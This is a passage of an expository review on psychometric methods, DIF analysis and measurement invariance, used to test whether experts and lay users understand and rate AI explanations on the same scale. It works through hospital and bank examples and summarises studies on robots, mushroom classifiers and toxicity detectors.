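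Testing companies often convert this ratio to the delta scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. The result here is −1.91, and the negative sign means the question is harder for lay users. The difference is large by the usual rule, which treats absolute values below 1 as negligible and those of at least 1.5 as large.

But 200 people aren't enough to be confident about its size. The standard error is about 0.79, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −3.5 to −0.4. The American testing organisation ETS calls DIF large only if it is also significantly greater than 1 in absolute value, and this example isn't. With the same percentages, it would take slightly more than 400 people to meet that condition. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) examines how strict such rules should be and how many test takers they require.

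In large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant. In *Psychometric Properties of the Adult Executive Functioning Inventory*, six of 14 items showed significant differential item functioning (DIF) by gender. The largest difference in difficulty was 0.42, well below the study's threshold of 0.64, which corresponds to about 1.5 on the delta scale.

The Mantel–Haenszel method can miss non-uniform DIF, because an advantage among low scorers can cancel out a disadvantage among high scorers. Logistic regression can detect both kinds:

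ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

Here P is the chance of a correct answer, S is the person's score on the whole test, and G is 1 for radiologists and 0 for lay users. If β₂ differs from zero but β₃ doesn't, the DIF is uniform. If β₃ differs from zero, the gap depends on the score, so the DIF is non-uniform. In the example, β₂ is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81, and β₃ is zero.

DIF alone doesn't make a question unfair. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) reports that most of the words linked to DIF in a set of school tests seemed to reflect skills the tests were meant to cover. Female students, for example, may write better than male students with the same total score. The hospital would have to make a similar judgement about a question that radiologists find easier. If users need to know what a shadow on the lung means in order to use the model, the question may belong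 in the test. If the hospital only wants to know who understands the model, it should reword or remove the question.

### When matching on the total score fails

All of these methods assume that people with the same total score understand the AI system about equally well. This assumption is reasonable if only a few questions are biased, but medical knowledge could help people answer most of the questions about a diagnostic model.

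Suppose the hospital's test has 20 questions of similar difficulty and discrimination, and 12 of them are easier for radiologists by one unit on the ability scale, which is a very large bias (2.35 on the delta scale). The advantage averages 0.6 units across the whole test, so a radiologist with the same total as a lay user has about 0.6 units less understanding. When the hospital compares radiologists and lay users with equal totals, the 12 biased questions seem to favour radiologists by only 0.4 units (0.9 on the delta scale), which counts as negligible. The eight fair questions seem to favour lay users by 0.6 units (1.4 on the delta scale), so the hospital would wrongly conclude that these questions are the problem.

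If all 20 questions favoured radiologists equally, the analysis would find no differential item functioning (DIF), and the bias would look the same as better understanding. DIF analysis can therefore identify questions that are unusual compared with the rest of the test, but it can't show whether the test as a whole favours one group.

A common remedy is to remove the questions with DIF, recalculate the totals and repeat the analysis until the results stop changing. But in the example, this could remove the fair questions first. Automated selection doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Analytic Selection of a Valid Subtest for DIF Analysis* found that one automated method, ATFIND, was less than effective at choosing the questions used to match people when the test measured a single ability.

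It would be safer to match people on questions the hospital has independent reason to consider fair. Scans on which the model is wrong half the time could work, since medical knowledge alone gives no overall advantage on them. But a score based on only a few such questions would be noisy, so people with the same score can still differ in understanding.

Small expert groups also make differences in difficulty hard to detect. With 35 people in each group, as in Verheyden and colleagues' study, and percentages like those in the worked example, a question's odds ratio would have to be about 3 before it clearly differed from chance. Recruiting more lay users helps, but if the hospital has 30 radiologists, even thousands of lay users can't make the comparison much more precise than one with 60 people in each group.

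### What researchers have tested so far

No published differential item functioning (DIF) analysis appears to cover a test of how well people understand AI explanations. DIF has been used elsewhere in AI research. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* uses it to find exam questions on which chatbots do unusually well or badly compared with people, but it doesn't compare groups of people with each other.

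The closest evidence comes from a test of AI literacy, which covers general knowledge of AI rather than one particular system. *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students* (Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 1,465 students in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States who answered 30 questions. Logistic regression showed uniform differential item functioning (DIF) by country in two questions. A question about how AI systems represent knowledge was easier for German students, and one about ethical principles was easier for British and American students. The researchers called both differences moderate and removed the questions. They found no DIF by gender.

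Encouragingly, 28 of the 30 questions seem to work similarly in two languages and three countries. On those 28, German students scored 0.50 units higher than British students and 0.61 units higher than American students, after adjustment for differences such as age and field of study. These gaps are substantial, given a standard deviation of 0.88. They may well be real, since more of the German students had taken a course on AI. However, the test was originally in German. If translation made most of the questions slightly harder, the analysis would have treated this as lower ability among the British and American students.

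Hornberger and colleagues didn't report analyzing DIF by expertise, and there are signs that such DIF could be a problem. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), students got a question about the limitations of AI wrong more often after a training course than before it. The question relied on a definition of "weak" and "strong" AI, taken from an earlier test, that didn't match how people use the terms. Someone who has learned the usual meaning is more likely to give the "wrong" answer, so the question could be harder for experts than for beginners.

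Researchers often take higher scores among experts as a sign that a test works. Markus and colleagues planned to treat higher scores among people with a computer science background as evidence of validity. This is a reasonable minimum requirement, but a test full of unnecessary jargon would also meet it. Checking whether computer scientists and others with the same total score do equally well on each question would be more informative.

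Hornberger and colleagues' data would allow a test for differential item functioning (DIF), since about 500 of their students had studied computer science. For AI explanations, researchers would first need to use the same questions more than once. Verheyden and colleagues found no validated test for fairness metrics, so they wrote their own, and they warn that its scores aren't directly comparable with those from other questionnaires. If several teams used the same questions about the same publicly available model, they could combine their small groups of experts to get enough people to test each question for DIF.

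## How to test whether ratings can be compared across groups

Researchers can test single rating items for differential item functioning (DIF). To test a whole questionnaire for measurement invariance, they usually use multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis, in which they fit a factor model to several groups at once and check whether its parameters are the same in each. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) calls this the predominant tool and cites a review which found that very few comparative studies in the social sciences test for invariance before comparing groups.

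### The four levels of invariance

The factor model for a single group has an intercept and a loading for each item. With several groups, each group g can have its own values:

x_ig = τ_ig + λ_ig η + ε_ig

As before, x is the answer to item i, η is the person's satisfaction and ε is the error. Researchers then test the model at four levels, each requiring more of it to be equal across groups. The table lists the levels, with examples of how an item in the bank's questionnaire could fail at each.

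| Level | What researchers hold equal | Example of a failure | What the level permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Lay users' answers form one factor, but engineers' answers form two, one about usefulness and one about completeness | Testing the next level, but no numerical comparisons |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Satisfied engineers agree more that "The list shows how accurate the system is", but satisfied lay users don't, because they can't judge accuracy | Comparing how much satisfaction varies and how it relates to other variables |
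| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Engineers rate "The list seems complete" 0.6 points lower than equally satisfied lay users, because they know what it leaves out | Comparing average satisfaction |
| Strict | The error variances as well | Some lay users misread a technical word, so their answers to one item vary more | Comparing observed scores more directly, including those of individuals |

The levels matter because satisfaction has no natural unit or zero point. If each group had its own loadings and intercepts, researchers could set average satisfaction to zero in both groups and the model would fit just as well, whatever the real difference between them. Equal loadings give the groups a common unit, and equal intercepts give them a common zero. Metric invariance without scalar invariance is like one thermometer in Celsius and another in kelvins. A rise of five degrees means the same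 on both, but a reading of 20 means a different temperature on each.

Researchers start with the configural model and add one set of restrictions at a time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Testing for Measurement Invariance*, they typically stop when a step makes the fit worse, then examine the items one by one to find the cause. For the configural model to pass, Leitgöb and colleagues want acceptable standardised loadings in every group, for example above 0.3 or 0.4, as well as a good overall fit.

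Metric invariance alone does not ensure that slopes can be compared across groups, although the table may suggest otherwise. Suppose the bank wants to know whether satisfaction rises as steeply with familiarity with AI among engineers as among lay users. Equal loadings put the two slopes in the same unit, but a slope can still be wrong if familiarity affects answers other than through satisfaction. For example, if people who know more about AI rate the completeness item lower at any given level of satisfaction, the slope will partly reflect that difference in rating.

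### One shifted item or four

Equal loadings and intercepts have a consequence that researchers can check. If α_g is the average satisfaction in group g, the difference between engineers and lay users in their average answer to item i is

(τ_i + λ_i α_E) − (τ_i + λ_i α_L) = λ_i (α_E − α_L)

A single difference in satisfaction therefore has to account for the differences on all the items, in proportion to their loadings.

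Suppose the bank's questionnaire has four items, each with a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 3.5 among lay users. Satisfaction averages zero among both engineers and lay users, so lay users average 3.5 on every item.

Suppose engineers and lay users are equally satisfied. Lay users have an intercept of 3.5 on all four items, while engineers have 2.9 on the completeness item and 3.5 on the other three. The engineers' overall average is then (2.9 + 3 × 3.5) / 4 = 3.35, so they look slightly less satisfied than the lay users. But a difference in satisfaction alone can't produce item differences of −0.6, 0, 0 and 0 when the loadings are equal. With enough people, the scalar model will therefore fit clearly worse than the metric one, and researchers can trace the problem to the completeness item.

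Now suppose the engineers are stricter about everything and have an intercept of 2.9 on all four items. They average 2.9 overall, and the difference is −0.6 on every item. The scalar model can reproduce this perfectly by keeping the intercepts at 3.5 and setting the engineers' average satisfaction to

(2.9 − 3.5) / 0.8 = −0.75

Under the model, engineers appear three quarters of a standard deviation less satisfied, although the true difference is zero. The bias is four times as large as in the first case, but the test can't detect it, even with a larger sample.

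The loadings don't have to be identical for this to happen. A shift proportional to the loadings is undetectable, and a uniform shift is almost undetectable if the loadings are similar. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, for example, a model with equal intercepts would predict the engineers' average on every item to within 0.08 points.

Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out a uniform difference in standards or in response styles that affect every item equally. This seriously limits comparisons of experts and lay users, because one of the more plausible differences between them is that one group is harder to satisfy in general. To detect such differences, researchers need evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as both groups' ratings of the same fixed examples (anchoring vignettes).

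### How much worse the fit may get

Researchers also have to decide how much worse the fit can get before it is too much. The traditional criterion, a chi-squared test of the difference between two models, depends heavily on sample size. Suppose each item in the bank's questionnaire has an error variance of 0.36 and a total variance of 1. With 30 engineers and 30 lay users, the test would detect the 0.6-point shift in the completeness item about 80% of the time, but a 0.2-point shift only about 13% of the time. To detect the smaller shift 80% of the time, the bank would need about 260 people in each group.

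With very large samples, the test can reject equal intercepts because of a difference too small to matter. With 2,000 people in each group, a 0.1-point shift in one item would almost always lead to rejection, even though it changes the average of the four items by only 0.025 points.

Leitgöb and colleagues report that the chi-squared test was often too strict in simulations. Many researchers instead accept equal loadings or intercepts if the fit index CFI falls by no more than about 0.01. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data that violated invariance and found that a much stricter limit of 0.002 worked well. Researchers often check the RMSEA too, and accept an increase of up to 0.01 or 0.015.

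The same fall in CFI can reflect different amounts of bias in different questionnaires. In the bank's example, a fall of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of about 0.2 points in one item, and a fall of 0.002 to a shift of about 0.09. If the loadings were 0.5 instead of 0.8 and each item's total variance were still 1, a shift of only 0.11 points would produce a fall of 0.01. The CFI's baseline, a model of unrelated items, fits worse when the loadings are high, so the same misfit lowers the CFI less, and a questionnaire with better items can pass with a larger bias.

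*Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* reviews evidence that the usual limits don't generalise well, and proposes simulating data from the researcher's own model to find suitable ones. This seems especially worthwhile for small expert groups. With 30 people per group in the bank's example, a change of 0.01 in CFI corresponds to about 1.2 points of chi-squared. Chance alone gives the chi-squared difference between the models a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the usual limit would be close to meaningless.

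Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, but the standard model treats them as continuous. *Fit Index Criteria for Multisample SEM with Ordinal Data* reports simulations with three-, five- and seven-point scales and between 200 and 1,000 people. Changes in CFI and RMSEA detected differences between groups better than a third index did, but the limits had to be stricter than the usual 0.01 for CFI and 0.015 for RMSEA. A five-point questionnaire that barely passes the usual limits may therefore not be invariant.

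Researchers can use an ordinal model instead of treating the answers as continuous. In this model, each person has an underlying opinion that can take any value, and marks the next answer up once that opinion crosses a threshold. The groups then need equal thresholds as well as equal loadings. Even that isn't enough to compare the average ratings people gave, because a difference in error variance can change those averages.

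Suppose engineers and lay users are equally satisfied, with an average underlying opinion of 4.5 in each group, and everyone marks the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. The standard deviation of these opinions is 0.5 for engineers and 1.5 for lay users, perhaps because some lay users misread the item. Engineers' ratings will average 4.48 and lay users' ratings 4.13. The noisier group looks less satisfied because errors can pull a rating well below 4.5 but can't push it above 5. Strict invariance therefore matters when ratings are near the ends of a scale, as ratings of explanations often are.

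### Comparing the effects of two explanations

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem of different intercepts by comparing how much each group's ratings change from one explanation to another. Suppose the bank randomly shows each person either explanation A, a detailed list, or explanation B, a short one. In group g, let η_A and η_B be the average satisfaction that each explanation produces. Errors average out, so for a single item the difference in average ratings is

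(τ_g + λ_g η_A) − (τ_g + λ_g η_B) = λ_g (η_A − η_B)

Subtracting B's mean rating from A's within each group cancels the group's intercept. If A produces one unit more satisfaction than B in both groups and the loadings are 0.8, lay users might average 4.3 for A and 3.5 for B, while the stricter engineers average 3.7 and 2.9. The engineers rate both 0.6 points lower, but the difference between A and B is 0.8 in each group, so the uniform shift that the invariance test couldn't detect doesn't affect this comparison.

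Comparing the sizes of these effects still requires equal loadings. If lay users use only half as much of the scale as engineers, their loadings might be 0.4, and the same gain in satisfaction would raise their ratings by 0.4 points, compared with 0.8 for engineers. The bank could wrongly conclude that the detailed list helps engineers twice as much.

The metric invariance test can detect differences in the pattern of loadings, but it also can't detect that one group uses less of the scale for every item. If all of the lay users' loadings are half as large as the engineers', a model with equal loadings fits perfectly by treating the lay users' satisfaction as half as variable. The model would then estimate the same gain in satisfaction as half a unit for lay users and a full unit for engineers.

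The bank could divide each effect by the standard deviation of the ratings in that group. If lay users compress all their answers by half, including the random errors, both groups again show the same effect. But this works only if real satisfaction varies equally within each group. If lay users agree with one another more than engineers do, dividing by their smaller standard deviation will exaggerate the effect on them.

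Researchers can avoid this difficulty if they only want to know which of two explanations a group finds more satisfying. For that, they only need the items to have positive loadings in that group. The bank can therefore learn that engineers prefer A and lay users prefer B without knowing whether a rating of 4 means the same to both groups. This may be all it needs to choose an explanation for each audience.

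The intercepts cancel only if the items keep their meaning from A to B. Otherwise, the difference also includes τ_gA − τ_gB, the change in the item's intercept. A detailed list might teach lay users how many features the system considers and so make them judge the list's completeness more critically. Their completeness rating could then fall even if they were more satisfied. The problem is worse if the bank compares an explanation with no explanation, because people can't sensibly rate the completeness of a list they haven't seen. Ratings near the top of the scale are also a problem, because lay users who already average 4.3 can gain at most 0.7 points from a better explanation.

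Researchers can partly test whether items keep their meaning by treating the people who saw A and those who saw B as separate groups in an invariance test. Harris, Alarcon and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks*, similarly compared ratings from two tasks, using a recent questionnaire on how trustworthy people consider a system. Nobody had tested the questionnaire's invariance before, and they found evidence that it works the same way in both tasks.

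This result is encouraging for researchers who want to use one questionnaire in several settings, but it doesn't show that engineers and lay users interpret the items alike. If a task made people stricter on every item, their ratings would also be hard to distinguish from those of people who found the system less trustworthy. Harris and colleagues call for more research on how far the result generalises.

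### Partial and approximate invariance

If scalar invariance fails, researchers can sometimes still compare averages by letting the problematic items have different intercepts across groups and holding the other intercepts equal. This approach is called partial invariance. In the bank example with one shifted item, the completeness item would get its own intercept among engineers, and the estimated difference in satisfaction would correctly fall to zero. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) used partial invariance for a questionnaire on trust in AI because the loadings were equal across nationalities but the intercepts of some items were not.

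*Approximate Measurement Invariance*, a handbook chapter, points out that partial invariance assumes that small differences are exactly zero and places no constraint on large ones. Methods for approximate invariance instead allow many small differences, and Leitgöb and colleagues describe two such methods.

In the Bayesian approach, researchers assume that intercepts and loadings differ only slightly between groups. They might give the differences in intercepts an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95% of them should be within 0.2 points of zero. The data can move the estimated differences away from zero, but large differences count as unlikely.

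The alignment method assumes that most items work the same way across groups and a few don't. It starts from the configural model and looks for the group averages and variances that leave a few large item differences between groups rather than many small ones. One common version roughly minimises the sum of the square roots of these differences. In the example with one shifted item, setting the difference in satisfaction to zero leaves intercept differences of 0.6, 0, 0 and 0, whose square roots add up to 0.77. Setting it to −0.19 would leave differences of 0.45, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, whose square roots add up to 1.83, so alignment sets the difference in satisfaction to zero.

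The next table compares the estimates from these methods, assuming large samples and items that all count equally. The true difference in satisfaction is zero in every column.

| Method | One item 0.6 lower | Three items 0.6 lower | All four items 0.6 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal intercepts for all items | −0.19 | −0.56 | −0.75 |
| Bayesian approximate invariance | −0.19 | −0.56 | −0.75 |
| Partial invariance or alignment | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

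Partial invariance and alignment give the right answer if most items are unbiased, but do worse than the other methods if most items are biased. When three of the four items have shifted, the unbiased item does not match the others, so both methods allow it to differ between groups and treat the other three as unbiased. DIF analysis has the same problem when most of the test favours radiologists. The Bayesian estimate is a compromise, because the usual assumption of normally distributed differences favours several moderate differences over one large one. All of the methods fail if every item has shifted.

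Researchers can't tell from the data alone which column applies. If they see differences of −0.6, 0, 0 and 0, the engineers may be equally satisfied but stricter about completeness, or they may be less satisfied by 0.75 units and unusually lenient on the other three items. The first explanation is simpler, but researchers can confirm it only if they know the items and the people. Here they have good reason to believe it, since engineers know what the list leaves out.

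Alignment can also fail altogether. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) applied it to a questionnaire with four factors. For the factor on scientists' integrity, the statistic for how well the loadings aligned, which should be close to 1, was negative, so the researchers didn't calculate an aligned score for that factor. Reporting each factor separately is more informative than giving a single overall score, because readers can see which part of the questionnaire doesn't support a comparison.

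### Whether invariance is necessary

The standard argument for invariance, made by Leitgöb and colleagues, is that without it, a comparison can miss a real difference between groups or show one that doesn't exist. Some researchers reject this argument, mainly in a debate about comparing values and attitudes across countries.

Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, argue that failed invariance tests are an arithmetic artefact of comparing groups with very different averages on scales with a highest and lowest answer. Suppose nearly all lay users mark 5, the highest answer, for whether the bank's list is clear. Even the most satisfied can't go higher, so the group's answers hardly vary and the loading is low. Engineers average 3, so their answers have room to vary and the loading is higher. The test fails even though both groups understood the item the same way.

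This is a good reason not to treat every failure as a misunderstanding of the item. But the scores still aren't fully comparable, because lay users with quite different levels of satisfaction all get the same 5. The average would probably still rank the two groups correctly, but it wouldn't show how far apart they are.

The debate is also about whether the items reflect the construct or define it. In a reflective model, such as the factor models above, satisfaction causes people's answers, so the answers should correlate. In a formative model, the items define the construct, much as prices define a cost-of-living index, and don't need to correlate. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) criticises Welzel and colleagues for treating questionnaires about values as formative without enough theoretical justification. For AI explanations, a formative score could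 make sense for a checklist that records whether an explanation gives reasons, states the system's accuracy and says what the applicant could change. But the bank would still need to know that engineers and lay users apply the same standard to each item.

In a 2025 paper, three psychologists take the criticism further. They argue that invariance testing developed from concerns about selecting individuals fairly, for example with intelligence tests, where researchers want to remove the influence of culture. When researchers compare societies, that influence may be part of what they want to measure. The psychologists therefore prefer to check whether a score relates to other variables as theory predicts, which they call nomological validity.

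The psychologists' example is an eight-item questionnaire on whether people consider their society fair, with data from 30 countries. The questionnaire failed the invariance tests, but its country averages correlated at 0.60 with the World Bank's indicators of the quality of government. Alignment reduced the standard deviation of these averages from 0.70 to 0.14 and weakened the correlation. The psychologists conclude that alignment removed real differences between societies.

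That interpretation is plausible, but a correlation with an outside variable can also reflect bias. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a reply to the paper, agrees that invariance tests shouldn't decide on their own whether a comparison is allowed. But in simulations based on the same kind of data, shifted intercepts could weaken, inflate or suppress a correlation between country averages and an outside measure. They inflated it when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2023) had made a related objection to earlier work by Welzel and colleagues.

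A study of explanations could easily have the same problem. Suppose researchers predict that people with more technical training will find simple explanations less satisfying, and compare average ratings across 30 professions. If training only makes people stricter raters, the averages will still fall as training increases. The bias the researchers needed to rule out will then make their prediction seem right and the scores seem valid.

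A more basic problem with comparing engineers and lay users is that there are only two groups. With two averages, any outside variable on which the groups differ will correlate perfectly with satisfaction, positively or negatively. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its approach needs many varied samples.

Correlating ratings with test scores within each group wouldn't reveal a difference in intercepts, because adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the correlation. Comparing ratings from engineers and lay users with the same test score would be more informative, if the test is equally hard for both groups. Lower ratings from the engineers would then suggest stricter standards, although they could also mean that engineers want something from an explanation besides understanding.

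The critics are right that a failed invariance test, like DIF in a test question, doesn't prove that an item is biased. Whether the engineers' lower rating for completeness is bias depends on what the bank wants to know. If it wants to measure general satisfaction, the item makes engineers look less satisfied than they are. But if it wants to know whether each group gets the information it needs, removing the item could hide a real gap that the engineers noticed in the list.

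The bank can show how this choice affects the result by reporting the difference between engineers and lay users on each item, and the overall difference with and without the completeness item. In the example with one shifted item, engineers' overall rating would be 0.15 points lower than lay users' with the completeness item and the same without it. The bank might then add the missing features to the engineers' list instead of treating engineers as harder to satisfy.

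## Whether experts and lay users judge explanations by the same standard

A failed invariance test can show that engineers and lay users answer an item differently, but not why. The reason depends partly on what the engineers are experts in. Researchers often call people "experts" whether they know a lot about AI, the subject of the decision or the particular tool.

### Three kinds of expertise

Each kind of expertise can affect a rating in three ways. It can change what people take an item to mean, so that the groups rate different constructs. It can change how much people demand before they agree with an item, which is a difference in how they use the scale. Or it can change how much the explanation helps them, which is a real difference in needs. The table gives examples from the bank.

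| Expertise in | Meaning of an item | Standard applied | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | An engineer takes "how the system works" to mean the model's calculations, a lay user takes it to mean the rules for getting a loan | An engineer knows what a short list leaves out | An engineer can use technical detail to find faults in the model |
| The subject | A loan officer calls the list "accurate" if the decision was right, even if the list misdescribes the model | A loan officer compares the list with the reasons a good colleague would give | A loan officer already knows why debt matters and learns less from the list |
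| The tool | A regular user rates months of use, a newcomer rates a first impression | A regular user compares this list with hundreds of others | A regular user knows which parts of the display to ignore |

Even among lay users, how much an explanation helps can depend on subject knowledge. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants said whether they knew the answer to each problem, might be able to solve it, or couldn't. Those who knew the answer could check the AI's solution without an explanation. Those who might have solved it did best with arguments for and against the AI's answer, while those who couldn't solve it did much better with any of the three types of explanation than with the answer alone. If participants who knew the answer rated the explanations as less useful, their ratings would be accurate.

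Differences in experience with a tool are easier to overlook than differences in expertise. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, based on the views of clinicians in Australian critical care, separates the usefulness people perceive at first from the usefulness they learn about over time. It links the first to initial trust and the second to later trust. A questionnaire after a single session can only capture the usefulness people perceive at first. If a hospital compares doctors who use a system every day with patients who have just seen it, the groups differ in experience with the tool as well as medical knowledge.

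### Students of AI and people who had never studied it

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared two groups that differed mainly in their knowledge of AI: 96 students on an undergraduate AI course in the United States, and 83 American crowdworkers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. All participants were 25 or younger, and the groups had similar levels of education.

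Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves, succeeding in some videos and failing in others, and differed only in the text they displayed. The first gave reasons, for example that it had to wait for a gap between the boulders. The second only announced its actions, as in "I will stand still". The third showed a column of Q-values, the system's estimates of how much future reward each possible action would bring, but the researchers didn't tell participants what the numbers meant or which action each belonged to.

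Participants then ranked the robots from first to third, and explained their choices, on five dimensions: how understandable the explanations were, how confident they felt in the robot, how intelligent it seemed, how friendly it seemed, and how willing they were to give it a second chance after a failure. Across both groups, the robot that gave reasons had 5.5 times the odds of a higher rank compared with the robot that announced actions, which had 2.66 times the odds compared with the robot that showed numbers.

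In the next table, a value above 1 means that people without an AI background tended to rank the robot higher than the AI students did.

| Dimension | Reasons | Actions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 0.66 | 3.09 | 0.11 |
| Confidence | 0.97 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| Intelligence | 0.72 | 1.96 | 0.65 |
| Friendliness | 0.28 | 2.83 | 0.44 |
| Second chance | 1.37 | 1.97 | 0.38 |

All the differences for the action robot are statistically significant, and so are the numbers robot's differences on understandability, confidence and second chance. None of the reasons robot's differences is significant, although friendliness comes close (p = 0.051). The robots' results aren't independent, because anyone who ranks one robot higher has to rank another lower.

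Someone who judges all the robots more strictly will give them lower ratings but rank them in the same order, so a uniform shift in standards can't explain these differences. The groups must have wanted different things from the robots or understood the questions differently. However, rankings can't show whether the AI students thought all three robots explained themselves badly.

The written answers suggest that the groups had different needs and also different ideas of what counts as an explanation. Some people without an AI background liked the action robot because its statements matched its movements, which reassured them that it was working properly. One AI student wrote that the same robot "gave no explanation". The AI students often valued the numbers because they hoped to use them to diagnose failures.

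Comparing scores alone can mislead, and the clearest example is the answers about intelligence. The groups didn't differ significantly in how they ranked the numbers robot's intelligence. But AI students tended to reason that numbers meant the robot was following an algorithm, even when they couldn't tell what the numbers were. Some people without an AI background thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand it, while others associated numbers with precision. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons.

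In the factor model, the same answer could depend on understanding in opposite ways. Working out what the numbers mean might make the robot seem more intelligent to an AI student but less intelligent to someone impressed by the mystery. Researchers could test this by labelling each number with its action for half of the participants. They could also show some participants random numbers. If the random numbers didn't change the rankings, neither group was using the content of the numbers.

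"Unwarranted" is a little too harsh a word for a few of the AI students, who worked out that the robot always chose the action with the highest number. Q-values don't show why the system prefers an action, but these students could use them to predict the robot's next move once they had learned which number belonged to which action. Many explanations of AI systems don't make such predictions possible.

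The groups' shared preference for the reasons robot is also hard to interpret. A language model trained on human explanations wrote that robot's sentences. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, describe this method as giving up an accurate view of the system's decision process for quick, accessible explanations. In their own studies, lay users found such explanations understandable when they fitted the situation and were relatable. In the robot study, people in both groups also said they felt personally connected to the reasons robot, and some enjoyed its jokes. Agreement between experts and lay users therefore doesn't show that either group was judging how well an explanation describes the system.

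The study could not randomly assign people to an AI course, and its students, who attended a research university, may differ from the crowdworkers in ways that age and education don't capture. The students had also just taken exams on reinforcement learning, the technique behind the robots, so they may have been unusually keen to find a use for the numbers. The study describes participants' reasons with words such as "some" and "many" rather than counts, so it's unclear how common each kind of reasoning was.

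### Mushroom experts and students

Subject expertise seems to change the task of judging an explanation. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) interviewed 39 people about a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or not. Some were mycologists or experienced mushroom enthusiasts, and the others were students with either a technical background or one in the social sciences and humanities. All thought aloud while looking at slides with common types of AI explanation, including feature attributions, rules and counterfactuals.

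Students who knew little about mushrooms tried to learn from the explanations but mostly found them insufficient. The mushroom experts used them to check the model's data against what they already knew. All the experts pointed out that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species. Some stopped interpreting the charts and talked about mushroom biology instead, either because they couldn't read the charts or because they thought the data were useless for identifying a species.

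On a questionnaire, the technical students and the experts both found the explanations rather understandable, while the other students found them rather incomprehensible. But Bobek and colleagues concluded from the interviews that neither the technical students nor the experts had fully understood the model. The technical students could read the charts but couldn't connect them to real mushrooms, while the experts related the charts to real mushrooms without asking how the model had produced its results. "Rather understandable" may therefore have meant to the technical students that they could read the charts, and to the experts that the content made sense. If so, the two groups' ratings measured different things, and the ratings alone would not reveal the difference.

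The interview probably encouraged this difference. The main question was what each chart showed about how to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, so it isn't surprising that the mycologists drew on their knowledge of mushrooms. The setting differed too, since teachers interviewed their own students in person and the experts took part by video call.

A better way to separate the two would be to have both groups predict the model's output for mushrooms it gets wrong, because knowledge of mushrooms doesn't help there. The researchers would need a less accurate model for this, because theirs was right 99.97% of the time.

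*Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) also suggests that experts add their own knowledge to an explanation, and cites a study in which experts' trust depended on whether the first classifications they saw were correct. Two doctors with the same training could therefore rate the same system differently because one started with an easy case. Researchers can prevent this from distorting a comparison by randomising the order of cases within each group.

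### Lay users who hardly differ

But Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, found little sign that AI knowledge affects understanding among ordinary users. They had 149 people spend 20 minutes checking a system that flags toxic comments. The system highlighted the most important words in each comment and showed their weights in a bar chart.

Nimmo and colleagues had participants rate their own understanding on a single question from 1 to 5, then take a test of nine multiple-choice and three open questions, worth up to 15 points. Neither gender nor previous experience with AI predicted either score. Older people did worse on the test, by about 1.3 points for every 20 years, and so did people who scored higher on openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity. Age and personality together accounted for only about 11% of the differences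 in test scores. The researchers suggest that lay users may be much more alike than different, and question whether explanations are worth tailoring to fine-grained characteristics.

This is consistent with the robot study, because almost everyone in the sample was a beginner. On a scale of AI experience from 0 to 10, participants averaged 3.15, and nobody scored above 6. Each extra point of experience lowered the test score by 0.13 points, with a margin of error of about 0.45. If the relation is a straight line, someone at 9 could score anywhere from 3.5 points lower to 2 points higher than someone at 3. The study is good evidence against large differences within its narrow range of experience, but it provides very little evidence about engineers.

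The two measures of understanding, a test and a rating, were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.014, and noise is unlikely to be the whole reason. The published regressions imply that test scores averaged about 11 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 2.7. If each point were a separate question, the KR-21 formula would put the test's reliability at roughly 0.65. Assuming a reliability of 0.75 for the rating, the true correlation is probably no higher than about 0.25.

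The rating and the test may also have measured different things. People rated their understanding of the AI system, but the test included questions about the interface, such as how to add words or adjust their weights. That might also explain part of the age difference, if younger people learn new interfaces faster. A DIF analysis by age could test this.

### Recent comparisons involving clinicians and engineers

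*Explaining AI Without Code* is one of the few studies in which experts and lay people rated the same explanations. Ten machine learning experts and ten novices used software that explained a model with three kinds of chart, then filled in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The novices gave higher ratings, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.082). The experts were more critical of how detailed and complete the explanations were.

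That pattern fits the bank's example of engineers who mark down only the completeness item. The researchers attribute it to experts' need for more depth, but experts may also hold explanations to a stricter standard of completeness without needing more detail themselves. To find out, researchers could add the details the experts say are missing. Better performance on a task such as finding an error in the model would show that the experts needed those details. If only their ratings rose, they had more likely been judging the explanation by a professional norm.

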